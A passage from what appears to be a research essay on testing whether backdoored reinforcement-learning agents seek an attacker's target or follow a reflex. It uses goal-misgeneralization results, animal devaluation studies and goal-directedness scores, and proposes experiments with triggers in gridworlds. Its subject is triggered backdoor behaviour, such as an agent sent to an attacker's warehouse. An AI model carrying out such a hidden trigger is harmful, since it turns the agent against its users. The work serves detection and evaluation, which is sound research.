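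The comparison was a program that cycles at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down, regardless of where the coin is. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points below the trained agent. With so many levels, chance can't explain that gap, but the agent's better survival can. The agent avoids monsters and lava, so it gets farther along the level and runs into more coins. In one recorded level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

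The raw difference understates the effect of seeking, since an agent that seeks the coin can't add to the successes that would have happened anyway. Suppose an agent seeks and always gets the target in a share $s$ of episodes, and otherwise finds it by accident at a rate $b$. Its overall success rate is $p = s + (1-s)\,b$, and therefore

$$s = \frac{p-b}{1-b}.$$

For the trained CoinRun agent, this gives $0.0363/0.445$, or about 8%. Even that is probably too high, because a skilled agent that ignored the coin would have a higher accident rate than the clumsy program.

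Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent with their own method, which uses unlabeled images of the new levels to work out that "get the coin" and "go right" are different goals. After a human picked the right one, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels and went back for coins it had passed. By the formula, it sought the coin about 36% of the time, or more often if it sometimes tried and failed. A program that ignores coins scores only 16 points lower, so it too seems to succeed more often than not.

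An equally skilled agent would give a better estimate of the accident rate. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this calculation implies, even when the coin had always been at the end during training. If the calculation used agents as skilled as those tested with the visible coin, the tested agents may have had a weak tendency to go for the coin after all.

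For a trojaned agent, the equivalent is to run it with the trigger on and the target invisible, and count how often it crosses the target's square. Comparing it with a clean agent that sees the trigger is also useful, but the clean agent may be heading somewhere else. If the trojaned agent passes through the middle of the grid on its way to a corner and the clean one doesn't, a target in the middle will seem to attract only the trojaned agent.

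### A destination that can move

The agent trained by Yang and colleagues went to the top left corner after a one-step trigger, even in grids with new holes, but the attacker's destination was always that corner. The missing experiment would move the destination to a new corner, mark it so that the agent can see it, and keep the trigger the same.

The original agent's field of view is too small for this, so a new agent would need to see the whole grid, or to have a sensor that gives the distance and direction of each marked square. The experiment could then run like this:

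1. Every episode has a green square, the user's destination, and a purple square, the attacker's. Both are present whether or not the trigger appears, so that the purple square can't become a trigger itself.
2. The trigger is still a colored patch that appears for one step. The agent earns 1 for ending on the correct square and loses 1 for ending on the other square or in a hole.
3. One group of agents trains with the green square always at the top right and the purple one always at the top left. The holes change in every episode.
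4. A second group has the same training, except that the purple square is in a random place in 10% of episodes, with and without the trigger. It is never in or near the bottom right corner.
5. In the test, the purple square is in the bottom right corner and the agent starts in the middle of the bottom edge. The green square stays at the top right, and the top left corner is empty.

After the trigger, an agent that follows the purple square should go right along the bottom edge. An agent that has learned to go to the old corner, or to move "up and left", should go to the empty top left corner. An agent that ignores the trigger should go to the green square. These three destinations are in different corners, so they are not easy to confuse.

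With 1,000 trials per condition, the standard error of each success rate would be at most 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect any effect worth discussing. The trials should be spread over several separately trained agents, since a single network might have learned an unusual rule. Triggered trials without the purple square would show how often the agent succeeds by accident, and that rate can be subtracted from the success rate. It would also be worth placing the purple square on each free square of one grid in turn, to make a map like the one for the cheese.

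Based on the cheese experiments, the first group would probably go to the empty corner. This would mean that the trigger selects a corner or a direction, but it would not make the triggered behavior a reflex. The dead end in the table could help show which of the two the trigger selects. The second group shows whether the network can learn a triggered search for the purple square at all. If these agents also went to the top left, it would be hard to attribute the first group's failure to its fixed corner.

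### When a failure has another cause

An agent may fail any of these tests because it can't handle the new layout or doesn't detect the trigger there. In either case, the failure isn't evidence of a reflex.

*Goal Misgeneralization* has an example of the first problem. Its agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew it. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed this partner skillfully past all the obstacles and kept losing reward. The agent did badly in both tests, but only the second shows what it had learned to pursue. A tester should therefore record the agent's path as well as its score. An agent that avoids every hole and arrives at the old corner is following some rule competently, while one that wanders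 or falls into a hole may not be following any.

The rats had the second kind of problem. When experimenters slid the maze sideways between trials, most rats failed to learn where the food was. Skinner and colleagues suspected that the rats hadn't noticed the move, because the views from the two positions were similar. They rotated the maze instead, which made the starting points easier to tell apart, and the rats learned the place as quickly as they learned a turn or a direction. Whyte found the same contrast in a water maze. Tests that only slid the maze would have led experimenters to conclude that rats are very bad at learning places.

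As in the swapped corridor, the tester checks for lost competence by running the agent's normal task without the trigger. In the grid, the tester should run this check with the green square in its usual corner and again with it in the bottom right corner, to see whether the untriggered agent still goes to it. The second run is needed because the triggered agent has to reach a destination that has moved, which is harder than reaching one in its usual place. The table shows how to read the two results together.

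| With the trigger, purple square moved | Without the trigger, green square moved | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the purple square | Reaches the green square | The trigger makes the agent seek the purple square |
| Goes to the old purple corner | Reaches the green square | The agent can follow a moved square, but the trigger selects a corner or a direction |
| Goes to the old purple corner | Goes to the old green corner | The agent uses positions for both tasks, so the result isn't special to the trigger |
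| Goes to the green square | Reaches the green square | The agent missed the trigger, or its effect wore off |
| Wanders or falls into holes | Wanders or falls into holes | The new layout is too unfamiliar to test anything |
| Wanders or falls into holes | Reaches the green square | Unclear: the triggered behavior is either rigid or poorly learned |

The third row may well be the most common result for agents trained with fixed destinations. It is not evidence that backdoors in particular are crude when the agent's ordinary goal is just as tied to a corner.

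To check that the agent recognizes the trigger, a tester can show the trigger in the familiar layout, wait a few steps until the agent has turned toward the old corner, and then move the purple square. This works because the trigger lasts only one step, so the agent has to remember it anyway. If the agent then carries on to the old corner, a missed trigger can't be the reason. The tester can also compare the agent's action probabilities in the new layout with and without the trigger. If they are the same, the trigger has no immediate effect there, although a recurrent agent might respond later.

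Moving the purple square by one cell, then three, then ten also helps distinguish an agent that becomes confused in unfamiliar layouts from one that goes to the old corner. The confused agent should get gradually worse, while the other should miss the square as soon as it has moved one cell and keep reaching the corner just as efficiently.

The last row of the table needs a further test. *Goal Misgeneralization* provisionally counts a network as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with little extra training compared with learning from scratch. A tester could therefore give the agent a few practice episodes in the new kind of layout, with the green square in many places and no trigger, and then repeat the triggered test. If the agent now finds the purple square, it probably failed before because it lacked experience with such layouts, not because it lacked a target. The practice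 must not include rewards for reaching the purple square after the trigger, because they would teach the behavior that the test is meant to detect. The tester also has to confirm afterwards that the trigger still works in the original layout, since even practice without the trigger can weaken a backdoor.

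## Tests that change what the outcome is worth

A car that finds the red circle wherever the tester puts it is seeking a target, but it might keep going there even after red circles stopped being worth anything. To find out, the tester has to change the target's value without changing the target itself. Psychologists have done this with rats since the early 1980s, using a procedure called *outcome devaluation*. They train a rat to perform an action for food, separately make the food unappealing, and then test whether the rat still performs the action when no food is given.

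### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and a control group to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the method was to pair the food with illness from a lithium chloride injection. In the final test, where pressing the lever delivered no food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. This happened both in an experiment that presented the two foods on separate days and in one that alternated them within each session.

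Feeling ill can't explain the difference, because both groups had acquired aversions, which a later test confirmed were about equally strong. No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't have discovered then that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned on separate occasions: that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. A rat that had learned only to press when the lever is there would have pressed as much as before.

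Animals can lose this sensitivity with practice. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, some mice had two daily sessions and others had seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked of either the flavor it had earned or the other flavor, which controlled for fullness. Mice given two sessions pressed less after drinking the earned flavor than after drinking the other, but mice given seven pressed about equally often after either.

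The test must be run without food. Balleine and Dezfouli note that even an extensively trained animal soon stops pressing if each press delivers the spoiled food. So if a trojaned agent keeps learning from penalties during the test, the tester will find out only that it can relearn.

Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that the evidence for a habit is usually the absence of a difference, which a small or noisy experiment can also produce. They also describe a human study in which about two thirds of the participants ignored the devaluation, yet the group average looked goal-directed. With trojaned agents, it would therefore be better to report results for each trained network separately.

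### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Devaluation makes an action's outcome less desirable, but the action still produces it. *Contingency degradation* instead leaves the outcome as desirable as before but delivers it whether or not the animal acts. In *Controlling one's world*, primates responded to a shape on a touchscreen for a reward. The experimenters then also gave them some of the same reward for free, which weakened the link between responding and being rewarded. In a comparison session, the animals got as much for free, but it was a different reward, so they still had to respond to get the original one.

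*Omission* makes the action counterproductive. Manusky and colleagues delivered the drink automatically every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the clock, so a mouse got the most drinks by not pressing. The mice with longer training pressed more and got fewer drinks than the others. They also pressed more in an unrewarded test the next day.

A tester could make the corridor's lava reward arrive every 20 steps regardless of where the agent went, or cancel it whenever the agent stepped left. An agent with a goal in Balleine and Dezfouli's full sense should adjust to either change after learning about it.

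### Stored values and calculated values

Reinforcement-learning theory explains these results by what the learner stores. A *model-based* learner stores a model of the environment, which consists of the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward $R$. When it has to choose, it uses the model to calculate the best action. A *model-free* learner stores the result of past learning, either as action values $Q(s,a)$ or as a policy, and has no model to recalculate it with.

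In these terms, devaluation changes $R$ and contingency degradation changes $P$. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) point out in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that a model-based learner can choose correctly from a distant state as soon as it learns about a local change to either. A model-free learner generally can't until it has traveled from that state to the changed one again.

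Suppose a model-free agent in the corridor has learned that entering the lava earns a reward of 1 while the light flashes. The tester starts the agent in cell 1, next to the lava, with the light flashing, and gives a reward of −1 for stepping into the lava until the agent has learned this. The tester then stops all learning and starts the agent in cell 3.

| Cell | Value of left, before | Value of left, after | Value of right |
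|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | -1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The agent walks left to cell 1 but does not take the last step. It goes back to cell 2, where left still has the higher value, so it moves between the two cells forever. A model-based agent would calculate in cell 3 that it no longer had anything to gain at the left end, and would have no reason to go there.

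Rats can behave a little like the shuttling agent. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson trained them to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. After the sugar was paired once with illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first just as much. They cut back on the first only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to two different motivational processes rather than to stored values, but it is still a reason for testers to record whether an agent sets out as well as whether it finishes.

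### Predictions that survive a change of reward

Some learners fall between the two types. The *successor representation* stores predictions of where the agent will go, separately from what each place is worth. Let $M(s,a,s')$ be the expected number of visits to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the usual policy, with later visits counted for less. The value of the action is then

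$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,R(s').$$

In cell 3 of the corridor, under the policy "step left", $M$ for the lava is 0.81 after a step left and 0.66 after a step right. When the lava's reward changes from 1 to -1, the values of those steps immediately become -0.81 and -0.66, so the agent steps right and passes the devaluation test without planning.

It does worse when the change is in where actions lead. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues that tests the two abilities separately. People learned that one starting point led, through a middle stage, to \$10 and another to \$1. They then relearned only the second half of each route. For some people the payments at the two ends had been swapped, and for others the middle stages now led to the opposite ends. In both cases, the second starting point had become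 the better choice.

A model-free learner would stick with the first starting point in both conditions, and a model-based learner would switch in both. A learner with a successor representation would switch when the payments changed but not when the connections did, because its stored predictions would still link the first starting point to the end worth \$10. People adapted to both changes, but significantly better to the change in payments, which suggests they use a mixture of methods.

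An agent with a successor representation would count as outcome-sensitive, but it would meet only half of Balleine and Dezfouli's standard until it relearned where its actions led. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* calls such behavior "not fully goal-directed". The top grade is therefore easier to meet than the psychologists' definition unless the tester also runs a contingency test.

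### Why a frozen network fails by construction

Most trojaned policies are networks whose weights are fixed after training. Without memory, such a network computes $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $o$ for the current observation. Devaluing the outcome changes the reward function $R$ but not $\theta$ or $o$, so the agent acts exactly as before, whatever it learned in training.

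The same is true of a clean policy. An agent that finds the exit of any maze will keep finding it after exits stop giving reward. Its failure to adjust is not evidence about the trigger, and an agent with a fixed response would give the same result.

The agent may still respond to changes it can see. A network that sees a wall, and has met walls in training, can go round it, even though *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) gives trying to go down a blocked path as an example of how model-free control can fail. But the agent normally can't see what an outcome is worth. A tester could paint a cross on the purple square to mark it as worthless, but the network would have had no chance to learn what the cross meant, and might no longer recognize the square.

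Backdoors add a further complication because the attacker's outcome is often already worthless or harmful in the normal task. Lava kills the corridor agent when the light is off, and the car in the driving task by Ashcraft and colleagues normally has to avoid the red circle. Teaching these agents in trigger-free episodes that lava or the red circle is bad would repeat what they have already learned, so the tester has to change the outcome's worth in triggered episodes.

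### Retraining on the outcome alone

The closest equivalent to the rat experiment is to let the network learn about the outcome, freeze it again, and then show the trigger from far away. In the grid with the purple square, it could run like this:

1. Make two identical copies of the trojaned agent.
2. Start one copy next to the purple square with the trigger on, and penalize it for stepping onto the square. Give the other copy the same number of episodes with a yellow square that has nothing to do with the attack.
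3. Check that each copy now avoids its own square about equally well.
4. Freeze both, start them far from the purple square, and show the trigger.

If the first copy no longer heads for the purple square but the second still does, general damage from retraining can't explain the difference.

The result would still be ambiguous, because a network uses the same weights for every state. In the corridor table, changing the value for cell 1 did not change the value for cell 2. In a network, penalizing the last step could also make the agent less likely to approach purple from five steps away, because the two views look alike. The agent would then seem to have worked out that the trip was pointless. Starting the agent where it can't see the square would reduce this problem, but the agent would have to be able to find the square from there, and the trigger would still be present in both situations.

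The tester can't avoid this by spoiling the outcome without any action from the agent. If the tester puts a PPO agent directly onto the purple square and subtracts a reward, the critic can learn that the square is bad. But the policy learns by making actions more or less likely, and here the agent took none, so its behavior wouldn't change unless the policy and critic shared weights. The tester has to let the agent take at least the last step, which means punishing part of the behavior under test.

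If the first copy keeps heading toward the square, even though the check in step 3 shows that it had learned to avoid the square up close, the policy is most likely model-free. A network with an internal planner should have been able to use the new information.

### Changing the outcome within an episode

A recurrent agent can respond to new information by changing its memory, even when its weights stay fixed. The tester could show the trigger, let the agent reach the purple square and receive a penalty, put it back at the start, and see whether it goes to the purple square again.

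The LSTM agent trained by Yang and colleagues could not be expected to pass, because the attacker's corner always gave the same reward. A fair test needs an agent that receives its rewards as an input and has trained in episodes where the purple square was sometimes worth visiting and sometimes not. But that training teaches the ability the test measures, so the agent's success would show only what a backdoor can contain, not what existing backdoors contain.

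The tester would also need to rule out two simpler explanations. The agent may have forgotten the trigger by the time it starts again, so the tester should run the same sequence with no penalty. The agent may also have learned a rule such as "after a penalty, go somewhere else". The tester can check for this by giving the penalty on a yellow square instead. An agent following that rule would still avoid the purple square, while an agent that kept track of what each square was worth would go there.

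Testing the agent at only one moment could also give the wrong impression. Watson and colleagues describe a theory in which an animal weighs the outcome before it starts a familiar sequence of actions, but not again until the sequence is over. An agent that worked this way would respond if it learned before the trigger that the outcome had lost value, but not if it learned this halfway to the square.

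### Giving the policy a new goal

Some policies take a goal as an input, such as an address or a marked square, so a tester can change the goal without retraining. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained an agent to walk to whichever of two places a cue indicated. The cue indicated one place more often than the other. Training pushed one of the agent's two recurrent networks to be as simple as possible, and the other network could override it. The complete agent reached the rarer goal from any starting point. With the overriding network removed, it ignored the cue and always headed for the more frequent goal.

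This test is harder to interpret than it looks when the policy is trojaned. Suppose a delivery robot takes an address as its input, and a trigger sends it to the attacker's warehouse. If the triggered robot goes to the warehouse whatever address the tester enters, we know that the trigger overrides the input, which is how the attacker trained the robot. The tester has changed what reaching the customer's address is worth but has left the worth of reaching the warehouse unchanged.

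A better input would specify what each place is worth, including the warehouse. The tester could set the warehouse's worth to zero and show the trigger. If the robot stopped going there, its behavior would be outcome-sensitive, although it might have memorized which action goes with which set of values. Testing combinations of values absent from training would make memorization a less likely explanation. An unusual value might also keep the network from recognizing the trigger, so as a control, the tester should set another place's worth to zero instead. If the robot still goes to the warehouse when the warehouse is worth zero, the attacker may have trained it to ignore these inputs in triggered episodes.

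### What a failure means for the grades

None of these tests can justify reclassifying a target-seeking agent as one with a fixed response. A model-free policy can learn the right step toward the attacker's destination from every position and around every obstacle, and still go there after the destination has lost its value. The table shows what to expect from different kinds of triggered agent, assuming each can learn about the change locally and was trained with enough variety to handle a moved target.

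| Triggered agent | Target moves | Target loses its worth | Actions lead somewhere new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed action or memorized trajectory | Misses it | Carries on | Carries on |
| Model-free and target-seeking | Finds it | Carries on | Carries on |
| Successor representation | Finds it | Changes course | Carries on at first |
| Model-based | Finds it | Changes course | Changes course |

The first two rows differ only in the first test. Psychologists have a similar disagreement about habits. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes one account in which a habit comes from stored values and another in which it is a stored sequence of actions. Devaluation alone would not distinguish these accounts. Watson and colleagues also report doubts about equating model-free control with habit at all, since model-free values still reflect which outcomes were good in the past.

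The red-circle car therefore still counts as target-seeking even if it would fail every version of the devaluation test. It probably would, because its training never rewarded it for responding to a change in what red was worth.

### Devaluation in language-model agents

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose but have not run a devaluation experiment on an agent built from a language model. They audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them, and checked one earlier experiment, but neither the audit nor the check measures how a machine responds to devaluation. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers predicted the size and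 direction of both changes when asked how a person would score, so GPT-4 may have been continuing a familiar kind of text.

The proposed experiment would reward an agent for its responses to cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. The experimenters would then make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. The aim is to compare two explanations of compulsive behavior in people:

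- If goal-directed control is weak, both copies should ignore the devaluation and know little about which response earns what. Silencing the pathway from cue to response should not help.
- If habit is too strong, only the copy with long training should ignore it. That copy should know what its responses earn, and silencing the pathway should make it sensitive again.

Schulz and Scheuber rely mainly on the silencing, because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways and its behavior alone reveals little about which one it uses. Manusky and colleagues similarly inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, in mice, and the mice with longer training became sensitive to both devaluation and omission. Moskovitz and colleagues had a similar result in a simulation of contingency degradation. Their agent, which they had built from two separate networks, adjusted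 more slowly the longer it had trained, and removing the simpler network reduced this effect. But Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current models rarely have such distinct components, and a trojaned policy may not have a separate pathway to silence.

A test of what the agent knows is easier to adapt. The household agents trained by Zhan and colleagues put a knife on the sofa after seeing the knife. A tester could ask such an agent where its current actions will leave the knife, then tell one copy that the sofa is no longer a suitable place and another copy that the table isn't. If the first copy correctly predicted the sofa but still puts the knife there, it has the relevant information but doesn't use it. If only the first copy stops, the behavior depends on more than seeing the knife, although the agent may just be obeying a new instruction about sofas.

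## Scoring the goal explanation against the reflex explanation

Any behavior at all maximizes some reward. If each step left pays 1, an agent that always steps left earns the highest possible return, so a perfect reflex looks like the perfect pursuit of a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the general recipe. For any policy $\pi$, let

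$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(s) = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward then behaves exactly like $\pi$. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses AI researcher Rohin Shah's version of this objection, that even a creature that just twitches maximizes some utility function (a rule that assigns a number to whatever might happen).

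For backdoors, the objection has some basis, because TrojDRL's attackers give such a reward in triggered states. But $R_\pi$ only restates the reflex. We must already know what the policy does in every state to write $R_\pi$ down, and it adds no predictions to those of "step left".

One reply is to allow only utility functions defined on outcomes, such as which end of the corridor the agent reaches. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids the trivial result this way, by leaving the agent's own actions out of the utility function. The outcomes must also be fairly coarse. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, points out that every object perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact consequences of its behavior and 0 to any others.

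The tester also needs cases where the two explanations predict different behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to square x of a maze. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on the way. The tester can distinguish these explanations by adding walls that force the agent to choose between x and y. Amin and Singh prove that if the agent behaves optimally and the tester can rearrange the environment at will, the number of experiments needed to recover the agent's rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

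### Twenty decisions in the corridor

The triggered corridor agent has two candidate rules, "step left" and "step toward the lava". Suppose a tester builds 20 corridors of different lengths, puts the lava on the right in each, and records one triggered decision per corridor. The agent steps toward the lava 17 times and left three times. If each rule has an error rate of 10%, the likelihood ratio is

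$$\frac{0.9^{17} \times 0.1^{3}}{0.1^{17} \times 0.9^{3}} = 9^{14} \approx 2 \times 10^{13}.$$

A tester who initially thought the reflex explanation a million times more likely than the goal explanation would still end up favoring the goal explanation by more than 20 million to 1.

Much of that ratio's size comes from the assumed 10% error rate. A reflex with that error rate would rarely fail 17 times in 20, so almost any other explanation fits the results better. Against an agent that steps at random, the lava rule is favored by only about 175 to 1. If the tester treats all error rates from 0 to 50% as equally likely for both rules, the ratio between them drops to about 1,340. This is still strong evidence, and it is a better figure to use when nobody has measured the error rate.

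Decisions on which the rules agree don't change the ratio. With the lava on the left, a step left multiplies it by 0.9/0.9 and a step right by 0.1/0.1. A thousand triggered episodes in the original corridor would therefore leave the ratio unchanged, although they could help the tester estimate the error rate.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 decisions are independent, but steps within one episode rarely are. An agent that misreads the layout at the start may go the wrong way at every step. A common correction divides the number of decisions by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of steps per episode and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. For four episodes of five steps with a correlation of 0.5, the 20 decisions count as about seven, and the ratio falls from $9^{14}$ to roughly $9^{14/3}$, or 28,000.

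Repeats can provide even less evidence when a policy has no memory or randomness, because it always does the same thing in the same situation. In the seven-cell corridor, the agent can stand in only five cells, so one swapped layout provides at most five separate decisions, however long the tester watches.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) built a more general version of this comparison. Their *device* chooses its next move from its last move and the type of cell in front of it. Their *agent* heads for one of four balloons by the best route, apart from occasional errors. Both explanations start with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates those probabilities as a triangle moves around a small grid along paths the experimenters chose.

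| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | 270 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy 66-step path is better evidence of a goal than the direct path, because it is longer and the balloon is harder to reach. Random movement is classified as a device mainly because the device model is flexible enough to fit it slightly better, so a "device" result can mean that neither explanation fits well.

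Another path headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device explanation fitted this path better when Orseau and colleagues assumed a single goal, but the agent explanation fitted far better when they allowed the goal to change. Similarly, a trojaned policy that competently pursues one goal before a mid-episode trigger and another after it could look like a device to a tester who assumes one goal throughout.

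The result also depends on which reflexes the tester allows. These devices can't count steps, so they can't represent "press left eight times, then wait". If an agent has memorized a trajectory that ends at a balloon, the goal explanation may score higher only because no allowed device can represent that trajectory. Allowing every possible program as a device causes the opposite problem, since a program that plans a route to a balloon is then a device too. The tester then has to use the prior to separate goals from reflexes, usually by penalizing long descriptions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also applies Bayes' rule to agents and other systems, but approximates the prior by sampling policies uniformly.

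### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the fixed error rate with a model in which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Their measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, is higher the better a utility function predicts what the agent does. For a known utility $U$, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find every average utility that some policy could achieve, from the worst to the best.
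2. For each of these levels, find the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy measures randomness, hence the name.) Together these policies describe how an agent pursuing $U$ might act at every level of skill.
3. Measure how well each policy predicts the real agent's actions, using the average logarithm of the probability it gave them.
4. Take the best of these predictions and subtract the result of guessing uniformly at random.

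In symbols,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_t \left( \log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|} \right) \right],$$

where $\Pi_U$ is the set of policies from step 2 and $|A|$ is the number of available actions.

For a single decision, the policies in $\Pi_U$ choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected utility. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ rises the policy picks the best action more often. In longer tasks, $u$ also includes the expected utility of later steps under the same policy. To find the best $\beta$, the algorithm compares the real agent's average utility with the model's. It raises $\beta$ if the agent does better and lowers it if the agent does worse.

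MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that has cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth -1. The best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which predicts a move toward the cheese with probability $2/(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.8$. The average log probability is $-0.50$, compared with $-0.69$ for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

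If we treat the 20 corridor decisions as separate choices like this one, the agent scores 0.27 per decision for seeking lava, or 5.4 in total, which corresponds to odds of about 220 to 1 over random stepping. This score compares the goal explanation only with chance and leaves out the reflex explanation.

Doubling every utility or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the measure. A utility that the agent can't affect scores zero. So does one that values every outcome equally, which would otherwise "explain" any behavior.

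When the tester doesn't know the utility, the score is the highest that any utility in a chosen class achieves. The class might contain every function of whether the mouse gets the cheese, in which case the only distinct options are wanting the cheese, avoiding it and not caring. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility as a neural network that takes the state as input, and adjust it together with $\beta$. This search can miss the best utility, so its result is a lower bound on the score.

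### Results in CliffWorld

The test environment for both versions was CliffWorld, a grid of four by ten squares. The agent has to cross from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge, and wind sometimes blows it toward the cliff. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling off the cliff and −1 for any other square.

In the first experiment, the agent took random actions some of the time. As the share of random actions rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and the score for an unknown utility fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

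The second experiment used optimal policies and made the goal wider.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. As the goal widens, the score for the true reward mostly falls, though it rises slightly at the end. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that values only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. A tester who trusted this score would get the agent's goal slightly wrong. With one goal square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the true-reward score, which suggests that the search missed the best utility.

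The low scores in the first experiment are a warning for anyone testing trojaned networks, because an agent that pursues an attacker's destination but is careless near holes could also score low. An agent that acted randomly only 10% of the time scored 2.4, while the optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8. Random errors next to a cliff lose a lot of reward, and a model that assigns low probability to such errors presumably predicts them badly.

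### Separate scores for triggered and untriggered episodes

A trojaned policy may have one goal with the trigger and another without it, so pooling episodes of both kinds can hide both goals. Suppose the corridor agent always goes to the exit when the light is off and to the lava when it flashes, and the light flashes in half of the episodes. Over all episodes, it moves toward the lava half the time, so its pooled score for lava is zero, the same as a random agent's.

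Scoring triggered and untriggered episodes separately fixes this. Another fix is to make the utility depend on the trigger as well as the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues recommend something similar for agents that receive their goal as an instruction, which is roughly how a trigger works here. If the trigger appears partway through an episode, the triggered score should start at that step.

A policy that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for cheese, since a negative $\beta$ predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an optional correction that makes the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random. With this correction, the corridor agent scores $-0.69$ for lava when the light is off and $+0.69$ when it is on, while a clean agent scores $-0.69$ in both conditions. The change between conditions reveals the trigger's effect, but a positive score with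 the light on doesn't show that the agent is looking for lava.

### A reflex with a perfect score

If the lava is always on the left, an agent that can only step left reaches it every time and gets the maximum score. Its score falls only when the tests include layouts where stepping left leads elsewhere. The table gives the signed score per decision for lava, treating each decision as a single choice.

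| Share of triggered tests with lava on the left | Agent that steps left | Agent that seeks lava |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0% | -0.69 | 0.69 |

The reflex is the same in every row, so the tester's choice of layouts determines whether it looks like a goal, chance or an aversion to lava. Without the sign, the reflex would score a perfect 0.69 even in the last row. The fairest of these tests puts the lava on each side equally often and calculates one score for all the layouts. If the tester scored each side separately and averaged the unsigned results, the reflex would again get a perfect score.

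The unknown-utility version is even easier for a reflex to pass. If the class includes utilities over the agent's position, "be as far left as possible" predicts the left-stepping agent perfectly in every row. This is a legitimate utility over outcomes, but it barely differs from the action of stepping left until the tester adds an obstacle. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables strongly affects the result.

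They also warn that the score applies only to the situations where they measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a difference in their first step leads them to spend the episode in different parts of the environment. They suggest that testing under deliberate changes might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this for future work.

### Scoring an agent that tries to lose

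The unsigned measure treats a perfect loser and a perfect winner alike because neither result is likely to be an accident. The signed version is easier to read for agents trained to lose, since a negative score for winning means the agent does worse than random play.

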